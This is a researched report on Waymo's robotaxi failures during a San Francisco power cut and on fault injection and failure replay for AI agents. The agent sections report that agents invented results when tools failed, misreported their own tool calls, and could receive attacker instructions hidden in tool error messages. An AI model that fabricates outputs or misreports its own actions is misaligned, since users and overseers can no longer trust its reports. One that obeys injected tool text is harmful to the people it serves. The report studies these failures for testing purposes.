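| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted, so the 96% could include both three-minute and forty-minute waits. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and emergency crews had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but city records show at least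 four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. However, the city also finds it hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

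After suspending the service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo staff later said they had not acted sooner because the company's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo to ask it to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

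### Why one event can overwhelm the staff

In a hypothetical example, a fleet's cars send its staff 10 requests a minute, and each takes 30 seconds to answer. The requests keep five people busy on average, and the company has 20 on duty, who can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send requests independently, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute only about once in ten million years.

If the power fails across the city and the rate rises to 100 requests a minute, the company needs 50 people to keep up. With 20, the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute. After five minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits about seven and a half minutes for a member of staff. The growth slows only when so many cars are waiting that few are left to send new requests.

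A company that plans for independent requests can keep proportionally fewer spare staff as it grows, because random variations partly cancel out. At an average of 10 requests a minute, the number typically varies by about √10, or 32% of the average. At 1,000 a minute, it varies by about 3%. But a power cut affects every car in the area at once, so their requests rise together. A larger fleet then produces a larger surge, and the company has proportionally fewer spare staff to handle it.

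In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for more than 3,000 cars in six US cities. It set staffing levels using its records of requests by city and time of day, and the number of trips it expected. Such records are useful for predicting demand on an ordinary Saturday evening, but they cover few city-wide power cuts. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

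Waymo's account and filing do not give the number of requests, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more staff it needed. If most of the 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 6 pm, the cars made about 19 a minute. Even if the cars had asked for help at every crossing and each answer had taken 30 seconds, ten people could have kept up with the average. But the requests may have come in a short peak, taken longer to answer, or concerned other problems such as blocked streets. Waymo also certifies its assistants for each type of request, so only some of the staff may have been qualified to answer them.

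Another possibility is that the software managed the queue badly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and described inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests as a problem across the industry. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival is inefficient when this happens, because a blocked car that gets its answer still cannot move until the car in front gets one.

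### When stopping is itself a hazard

Waiting is a reasonable fallback when a single car can't determine how to proceed at a junction. Driving into the path of another car could kill somebody, while a short wait usually delays other drivers by a minute or two. In one exception, on 1 March 2026, a single Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, KQED reported.

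When many cars stop at once, the danger to others grows quickly. Suppose an ambulance has to pass through ten junctions, and a stationary car blocks each one independently with probability p. The chance of a clear route is (1 − p)^10, which is 90% when p is 1% but only 35% when p is 10%. Ambulances can often steer around one car, but that is harder in a street already full of traffic.

A tester who scored each car separately could therefore have recorded hundreds of safe failures on a night when the fleet as a whole failed unsafely. The ambulance's 40-minute delay shows that stopping was not a safe fallback for the fleet, whatever happened to the patient.

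Smith argues that a stop in a traffic lane should not count as a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to this concept. If a car just pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it doesn't.

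### The critics and Waymo's reply

Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event a failure of operational management rather than of software. He was also concerned that thousands of robotaxis could stop at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters analysis, iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

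The problem was foreseeable. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads blocked by driverless cars. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), published two months before the power cut, recommends that regulators ask companies to prove that people will be safe if electricity or communications fail.

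Waymo told the commission that its cars had handled dark signals successfully in "the vast majority of situations", and that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's rulemaking. At a city hearing in March 2026, it was more apologetic and accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps". One of its managers, Chinmay Jain, said the company could increase the number of remote assistants to match demand. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity or how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

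Koopman's description seems right, since the cars could usually cross the junctions and a manager could have parked the fleet an hour earlier. But it is incomplete, because the software also contributed by sending staff so many requests in the same conditions.

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that managers can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut. Cars that meet dark signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). For emergencies, Waymo announced better response protocols, closer coordination with the mayor's team and updated training for emergency crews. It later added more training for the people who answer its emergency line and a system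 for handling the most urgent problems first.

Reducing the number of requests is probably a better fix than hiring more staff because it works at any fleet size, but it also removes a human check. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. By the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 2,300. Staff had also confirmed some of those crossings, so Waymo would need separate tests of cars that cross without confirmation.

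### What regulators did in 2026

California tightened its rules during 2026 but also allowed Waymo to expand. At a conference before the Public Utilities Commission in January, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. In August, they found the reply "responsive" and approved service in more of the state, in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). "Responsive" means only that Waymo answered the question, and does not imply that anyone tested its procedures. San Diego's transit agency had objected that Waymo's cars might block its buses and trams, citing the San Francisco power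 cut. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for road safety. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, covers permits, airports and similar matters, and has no section on the power cut.

The California DMV adopted new rules in April, after a process that began in 2024. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. If officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

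Companies must now report every "immobilization", including whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilization as a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while it waits for advice, then drives on by itself, does not meet this definition. Most of the 1,593 stops would therefore not count as immobilizations, although the commission collects separate data on stops of two minutes or more.

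San Francisco had asked the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. It also wanted companies to be required to test those plans with city agencies, in discussion exercises and, on request, on real roads. The DMV's summary of its new rules does not mention such exercises.

### Later disruptions

The fleet's later problems in San Francisco had different causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service during a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

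These two events show the limits of the repair for dark signals, but not whether it works, because neither was a power cut. An alert that counts requests about traffic lights will not detect a flood, and a car with an empty battery cannot move however quickly staff respond. By August Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, where its cars kept meeting unexpected situations, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

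### A test that could have exposed the problem

A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. To find the overload, testers would have had to simulate the city, the fleet and the staff together. They could start with a simple estimate:

requests per minute = cars in the dark area × dark signals each car meets per minute × share of crossings at which it asks

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 cars each meet a dark signal every five minutes. If they ask for help at 10% of the signals, they send 10 requests a minute. If the streets become so chaotic that they ask every time, they send 100. Twenty people who can together answer 40 requests a minute reach their breaking point when the cars ask at more than 40% of the signals. Waymo could have used its records of smaller outages to estimate how often the cars would ask. It should also have tested after dark,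 since the real surge began at about sunset, when unlit streets may have made the cars less certain.

The full test would use a computer model of the streets, with the real driving software in at least some of the simulated cars. Testers would switch off the traffic lights in 5% of the simulated city, then 10%, 20% and 33%. The cars' requests for help would go, without warning, to whichever staff were on duty, through a training copy of their software. A separate team would have to cover the real cars during the drill. The test should also include the usual number of requests from other cities, because the same staff serve them all.

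The simulated cars have to block the road when they stop, because the cars stuck behind them may send requests of their own. Testers would send simulated ambulances and buses through the streets and measure how late they arrive. Other testers would play 911 dispatchers and phone the emergency line. The plan might require staff to answer 99% of requests within 15 seconds and every emergency call within 30 seconds, with no ambulance delayed by more than a minute.

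Testers should repeat the drill with a slow mobile network and then with none, since a power cut can also disable phone masts. Waymo says that a car without a connection can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That may work for one car, but several hundred cars looking for a space at once could fill the kerbs and then the traffic lanes. The simulation should also include the depots, because Waymo's own buildings lost power, and the batteries, which will run down if the cars cannot charge.

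The drill should also time the decision to suspend the service. On 20 December, that decision came 55 minutes after the surge began. Testers could repeat the simulation with the fleet parked after 5, 15 and 30 minutes to find out how much delay the city can tolerate, and set the alert to match.

An earlier near miss could have prompted such a test. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency in San Francisco, 911 dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

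## Injecting faults into AI agents and their tools

A software agent depends on other programs. To handle a refund, for example, it might call a language model a dozen times, look up an order in a database and ask a bank to send the money. Any of these steps can fail partway through the task. Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure, such as a timeout or a false reply from a tool, to see how the agent responds.

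### Chaos engineering

Engineers at large internet companies tested ordinary software by injecting faults before AI agents existed. Netflix's Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down servers to check that the rest of the system starts new ones automatically. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the general method, chaos engineering, as testing predictions about a system's resilience by injecting faults while the system is in live use. Because the tests run on the live system, engineers don't have to build a realistic copy of it.

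The engineers first choose a measure of normal behaviour. For a video service, it might be the share of videos that start within two seconds, which is normally 99.9%. They predict that this share will stay the same if one server stops, then stop a server and compare the result with normal operation. If far fewer videos start on time, they have found a weakness while they are watching and can switch the server back on.

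The same steps work for an agent. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 96% of test requests correctly. The testers might predict that if the order database fails, the agent will pay no refunds and tell every customer to expect a delay. They then make the database fail and count the refunds.

The comparison takes more runs for an agent than for a server. *Game Days for Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an agent that meets the same timeout three times may retry the call the first time, use a different tool the second, and invent a result the third. Testers therefore have to run each task many times with the fault and many times without it, and compare the rates.

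### Replies that look normal but are false

When a server stops, the programs that use it receive an error or nothing at all. An agent's tool can also return a correctly formatted reply that is false. If the order database returns a price of £900 instead of £90, the record still has all its fields, so it passes a format check and the agent refunds £900. Missing data can be just as harmful, because a language model can make up a plausible number where an ordinary program would usually crash.

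A silent failure raises no error at the time, so no fallback takes over and the system carries on to produce a bad result. Shutting down servers at random rarely causes such failures. To find them, testers have to alter the content of replies and check the outcome in the outside world. For the refund agent, that means checking how much the bank paid out, because the agent's closing message will probably report success.

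### Where a fault occurs and how long it lasts

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that injects faults in three places.

| Place | Faults the tool can inject |
|---|---|
| Call to a language model | Delay, timeout, network error, refusal because of too many requests, malformed reply |
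| Call to another tool | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed reply |
| Message between agents | Delay, loss, shortened text |

Other testers inject faults into the protections around an agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), for instance, includes runs in which a fault bypasses a safety check.

A small fault can have a large effect on the whole task. Seyedghorban and colleagues injected a single one-second delay into ChatDev, a group of agents that design, write and test software together. Delaying one model call made the task 48 seconds longer on average, and delaying one message made it 59 seconds longer. The medians were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average. The number of steps agents take also varies from run to run, so part of the difference may be chance.

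Faults also differ in duration. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes from research on dependable computing. A permanent fault, such as an expired password, recurs on every call until someone fixes it. A passing fault, such as a brief network failure, goes away on its own. An intermittent fault comes and goes, usually in bursts.

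The best response to a fault depends on how long it lasts. If a tool fails on 30% of calls and the failures are independent, three attempts all fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but if a password has expired, every attempt fails. Waiting before each retry also helps because intermittent faults come in bursts.

### A payment that goes through twice

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for £400:

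1. The agent calls its payment tool, which sends a request to the bank.
2. The bank transfers £400.
3. The bank's reply gets lost, and after 30 seconds the tool reports a timeout.
4. The agent treats the timeout as a failed payment and calls the tool again.
5. The bank transfers another £400, and this time the confirmation arrives.
6. The agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

The agent's log shows one failed call and one successful one. Only the bank's records show two payments.

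When a payment request times out, the agent cannot tell whether the bank has paid. Suppose 40 of 100 timeouts happen after the bank has paid. An agent that always retries will pay 40 invoices twice, and one that assumes success will leave 60 unpaid. The usual remedy is for the agent's software to give each payment its own identifier and send the same identifier with any retry. If the bank has already made a payment with that identifier, it does not make another. Engineers call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as making it once.

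In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this remedy with simpler actions, such as adding an alert or updating a support ticket. In one set of trials, the action took effect but the reply arrived late or not at all. Three simple versions of the agent's software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the action moved a case from one state to another, and the receiving system rejected the repeat because the case had already moved. The full version, which used identifiers, repeated no actions.

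The full version also recorded each action before starting it, and after a failure it checked the receiving system's records to see whether the action had happened. When Xu switched off only this check, there were still no repeats, but in all 199 trials the software could not determine whether the action had happened. For the invoice, the identifier prevents a second payment, and the check shows whether the first one went through. A bank could do both by answering a repeated request with the original receipt.

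These protections slow the software down. On one of Xu's machines, the full version completed 3 actions a second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. The full version also marked an action as finished only if it had saved evidence, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Leaving an action unresolved is safe for a payment but too cautious for a weather lookup. Xu replayed recorded model replies to 24 invented cases, so the results concern the software around the model and do not show how often a live model would retry.

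To reproduce the double payment, testers have to let the request reach a test bank and then discard the reply. If they block the request and report a timeout, no payment takes place, so a retry is the right response and the test cannot reveal the problem.

### Faults in tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A task succeeded if the final records were correct, for example if the cheapest flight was booked in the right name. In the main fault condition, about 17.5% of tool calls failed.

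Gupta compared ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which also reviews its own mistakes. ReAct's success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points under faults and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so the extra reflection did not help.

Gupta also injected one type of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies and 93.75% when the tool refused calls because there had been too many. Gupta concludes that these refusals did the most damage, but the gap between the best and worst results is only four runs, which could easily be chance. The benchmark's timeouts replace the tool call, so the action never happens. The high score for timeouts therefore doesn't show that these agents would avoid paying an invoice twice if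 the first payment went through but the reply timed out.

Iannillo and colleagues wanted a more realistic mixture of faults. They studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories. A language model sorted 57,240 discussions by fault type and duration, and researchers checked a sample of 117. Of the failures they used, 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were late or missing replies. Most of these failures (91%) were permanent.

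Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools and injects faults in these proportions. They ran 25 tasks with two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, and another model graded the results. With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, a drop of 60%. The share of runs that the agents finished fell much less, from 95%–100% to 88%–97% depending on the model and framework, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

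The 60% drop partly reflects tasks that the faults made impossible. Most runs got a permanent fault at the first tool call, and it affected every tool until the end. On many tasks, the best an agent could do was say that the task was impossible. In one run, the agent told the user that the map search was unavailable and offered another approach. The grader gave this safe failure a 0.

The grader also made the opposite mistake. It gave 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task to an agent that did every conversion from memory instead of using the unit converter as it was supposed to. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, agents gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from the tools. They also did this in 21 runs without faults, so the faults were not the main cause.

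In the reasoning the researchers examined, the agents never worked out that a fault was permanent. They retried with small changes to the request or moved on to a similar tool. One agent called the same broken tool 12 times in a row.

### Faults in model replies

A language model's reply can also arrive late, incomplete or not at all, for example because the serving software is under heavy load. AgentChaos, a 2026 tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, intercepts the model's replies on their way to the agent. It can replace a reply with an error, a timeout or an empty message. It can also cut the reply to 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. Each fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls.

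The researchers tested four systems of cooperating agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The table shows the average drop in success rate across the faults, in percentage points.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
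| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost the most performance with every model. It works as a pipeline, in which one agent plans, another writes the code and another corrects it, so an early fault affects everything that follows. A single early fault reduced a pipeline's success rate by up to 84 points. AutoGen and EvoMAC work in repeated rounds, which gives them more chances to correct a mistake. The developers state that the order of the systems is the same for all four models, but their figures support this only for MapCoder. EvoMAC, for example, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2.

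Shortened replies did more damage than crashes. An error message usually leads to another attempt, but if a reply gives only the first three steps of a ten-step plan, the next agent can write tidy code for those three. Shortened replies were also the hardest fault to diagnose, and the methods tested identified them only 4.3% of the time.

### Faults in messages between agents

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into the messages that agents send each other. They ran three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) on 100 tasks from existing benchmarks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed, though some of these would have failed without the fault.

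The agents worked in one of three arrangements. In the sequential one, a planner instructed a worker, and the worker's evidence went to a verifier and then to an agent that made the final decision. The flat arrangement added a direct route from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor instructed the worker and checked the evidence. When faults were injected, the flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

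How much a second route helps depends on where the fault occurs. Five of the six main faults affected the worker's evidence on its way to the verifier, and the direct route carried a copy that the injector did not touch. When the fault instead removed the original request to the worker, before any copy had been made, the arrangements differed by no more than half a percentage point.

The most harmful fault also depended on the task. In the flat arrangement, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and every software repair to fail. A ranking of faults based on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

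### How often failures are silent

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, 20.7% of which were silent. The rate of silent failures varied greatly with the type of fault.

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
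| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A lost message leaves the next agent with nothing to work on, and the software usually detects the failure. A message with missing content is still readable, so the failure can go undetected. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task required the evidence. Some of these silent failures would therefore not have misled a user about the answer.

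The second route mainly removed failures that were easy to see. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs in the sequential arrangement and 16.6% in the flat one, but their share of all failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6%. An operator who adds backup routes can expect fewer failures, but a larger share of them that nobody notices.

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tools. Five agents were each scored out of 10 on 12 types of fault. Their average scores ranged from 8.6 to 10 for faults in running a tool, but only from 4.2 to 5.2 for faults in the quality of its data.

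### Whether larger models cope better

In these studies, a larger model made little difference. In tests with MCP-Injector, gpt-oss-120B finished 91.1% of runs under faults and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B finished 95.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. The larger model also kept no greater share of its fault-free score, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real difference in either direction. The two models scored similarly without faults, so the tasks were poorly suited to showing any advantage of the larger one. Gupta found that GPT-4o was no more reliable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, though it cost 82 times as much.

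In a direct comparison by Zhou and colleagues, changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, and changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The choice of model mattered more within the flat arrangement, however, where 36.8% to 61.6% of the tasks that succeeded without a fault failed when one was injected, depending on the model.

This makes sense, because no model can recover a message that never arrived. A better model can make more use of what remains, or detect and report that something is missing, but several of these benchmarks give no credit for that. The strongest models in the studies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also about a year old. The results are a good reason to test a new model under faults, but they do not show that the best current models perform equally badly.

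### How the agent receives an error

An agent that receives an error has to decide whether to retry, correct the request or stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego found that this decision depends on where the error appears in the conversation as well as on its wording. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Normally, the error appears as the result of the tool call. With this setup, five of the six models in the first study retried the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. The researchers tried adding a sentence of advice, for example that a retry should succeed. They also tried moving the error and the advice into a message in the user role, with the record of the failed call either kept or deleted.

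Most models did better with the advice and with the error in the user's position, but deleting the record could hurt performance. When Llama-3.3-70B met an error it could not fix, it correctly stopped 95% of the time with the normal format. It stopped 2% of the time when the record was deleted and the note was attached to the user's original message, but every time when the record was kept and the same note followed in a new message. For most of the other models, the two formats with the note worked about equally well.

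Woo and colleagues built the better format into the software that runs the models. This raised the success rate on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with broken tools, by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores longer tasks by their final state and also includes silent faults. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, because it had to infer the type of fault from the text. An alternative that was given the actual fault type scored a further 17 to 19 points higher. Tool developers could provide this information by stating in each error whether a retry can succeed.

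In a smaller test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. It wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs with the normal format. With the new format, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. Twelve runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

The new format has its own risks. Advice to retry after a timeout is what causes the double payment, and the researchers did not measure whether repeated calls had harmful side effects. They recommend limiting the advice to calls that only read data and to systems that prevent duplicates, such as Xu's. The format also moves text from a tool into the user's position, where a model may give it more authority. An attacker who controls a tool could hide instructions in an error message.

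Faulty content needs a different remedy, because resending a corrupted message only repeats the error. In another test, Zhou and colleagues combined two protections. One resent lost messages and removed duplicates, and the other checked whether a message contained the required evidence and, if not, fetched it again from the source. Of 106 failures, resending and removing duplicates fixed 67.9%, and the evidence check fixed the rest. Fetching the evidence again failed when the fault also affected the new messages. In the sequential arrangement, none of 18 such runs recovered.

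### Invented fault rates and simple tasks

A benchmark's success rate depends on how often its faults occur, and Gupta chose the fault rates by hand. If 17.5% of calls fail and a task takes ten calls, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.825^10, or about 85%. If 0.5% of calls fail, it is about 5%. If faults cause an agent to fail unsafely in one tenth of the tasks where they occur, they cause unsafe failures in about 8.5% of all tasks at the higher rate and 0.5% at the lower one. A developer can inject faults to measure how the agent responds to them, and use the logs of the agent's own tools to find how often they occur.

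Bug reports are only a partial substitute for such logs because they show which faults people report but don't measure how many calls fail. Few people report a network problem that disappears in a second, which helps explain why passing faults made up less than 1% of Iannillo and colleagues' mixture. Passing and intermittent faults together accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 faults that took effect in their experiment, so we can learn almost nothing about either from its results. Iannillo and colleagues call their mixture a stress profile for this reason.

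The tasks are also simpler than much real work. One of Gupta's tasks is to book a single meeting in an empty calendar. The coding agent in Woo and colleagues' study had only six tasks, and each of Iannillo and colleagues' tasks used a single tool server. A real agent may work for hours with dozens of tools, which gives a false reply more time to affect later steps. A low failure rate on short tasks is therefore weak evidence about long ones.

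### Precautions on live systems

Testing in live use avoids unrealistic tasks, but it is more dangerous for an agent than for a video service. A viewer whose video stops can press play again, while an agent that receives a false price may send real money to a customer. The harm can also outlast the test if the agent saves the false price in its memory or in a customer's record.

Gupta recommends injecting faults only before release, as do Iannillo and colleagues. MCP-Injector passes every call through unchanged until someone turns on the faults, and it labels each false reply so that logging software can distinguish it from a real fault. Testers should keep these labels out of the text that the model reads, or the agent may respond to the label instead of the fault.

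The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends injecting faults at least once a month, in an environment that is safe to break. It also advises developers to write down in advance which fallback they expect to take over, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take.

If a developer still needs a live test, it is safest to start with delays and errors in tools that only read data. The developer can limit the faults to a small share of requests and stop the test automatically after the first wrong action. False replies and lost payment confirmations should be tested in a copy of the system with a test bank account. After each test, somebody should check the agent's memory and records for false data before anyone uses them again.

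## Replaying recorded failures of AI agents

Fault injection tests an agent against failures that its testers have thought of. Developers can also build tests from failures that have already happened, but they have to reproduce each failure to find its cause and check that a repair works. Running the same inputs again is often enough to reproduce a failure in an ordinary program, but an agent may succeed the second time or fail in a different way.

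### Why a rerun may not reproduce a failure

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can diverge at any step. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but a reply can still change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, as it did in Kadadekar's tests of refusals. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab identifies this effect as the main reason hosted models' replies vary.

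The world also changes between runs. If an agent refunds an order by mistake on Monday, the order already has a refund when the task is rerun on Tuesday. When Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce one failure in *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered the first time, because there had been too many requests.

Luan and colleagues ran three systems of cooperating agents on 200 web tasks, with the temperature at zero, and collected 536 failures. When they reran each failed task three times from the start, the same failure occurred 68% of the time, but only 41% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. Most of the other reruns failed in a different way, and three attempts solved only 6.9% of the tasks. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

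Other tests show similar variation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. In 31% of its 876 combinations of model and task, some of the three runs succeeded and others failed.

A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a repair works. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 reruns all succeed is 0.95^20, about 36%, even without a repair. A rerun may also succeed by accident. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The first run failed because the web pages the agents read did not contain the figures. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but wrote that they were relying on general historical patterns.

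### What to record

A replay needs everything that influenced the run and could be different next time:

- the versions of the model, the prompts and the agent's own code, and settings such as the temperature
- each request to the model and its full reply, including any documents that the software added to the request
- each tool call, with its inputs and its reply or error
- the order of events, the time on the clock, and any random numbers or identifiers that the software generated
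- the agent's memory and files at the start, and every change to them

It is easy to forget to record clock readings and random numbers, but a replay on another day would take a different path without them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) requires the agent's code to take them from the record instead of from the computer. A recorder that captures only network traffic also misses tools and memory that run on the same machine as the agent.

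An agent's own account of what it did is not a substitute for a record of its tool calls. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported a search in Montreal when its request had named Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam's software therefore intercepts tool calls and writes them to a log that the agent can read but not change.

Investigators need much of the same information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools, and give investigators access on request. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which covers security incident reporting, adds the model's written reasoning and a tamper-resistant history of its memory. Such records can contain passwords and private messages, which developers should remove before saving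 the records, while keeping the fields that a test will check.

### Kinds of replay

Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, distinguish three ways to use a record. Their example is an agent that investigated why customers could not connect to a database. It found that one of three servers had stopped accepting connections and traced this to a lack of memory.

The simplest use of a recorded failure is to read the record step by step. Nothing is rerun, so this is safe and takes almost no computing power. Staff can see what information the agent had at each step, but not what it would have done with different information.

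A developer can also give a new model the recorded tool replies, so that it has the same evidence about the three servers, and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. Vispute and Kadam propose to do this with 50 past incidents before changing a model or prompt, but they have not yet published results. The method can also help show whether an old fix is still needed. Developers use a related method on ordinary conversations to forecast how a new model will fail.

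In a live replay, the agent repeats its original plan on the real systems. This shows whether the database works now, but it may not show what went wrong before. It can also do harm, because an agent that replays a payment on a live account pays twice.

### Cut-point replay

None of these methods is ideal for testing a repair to one part of an agent. Reading the record doesn't run the repaired code, and a live replay may not reproduce the conditions that caused the failure. In *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), developers choose which parts of the agent run live, and the outputs of the other parts come from the record. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

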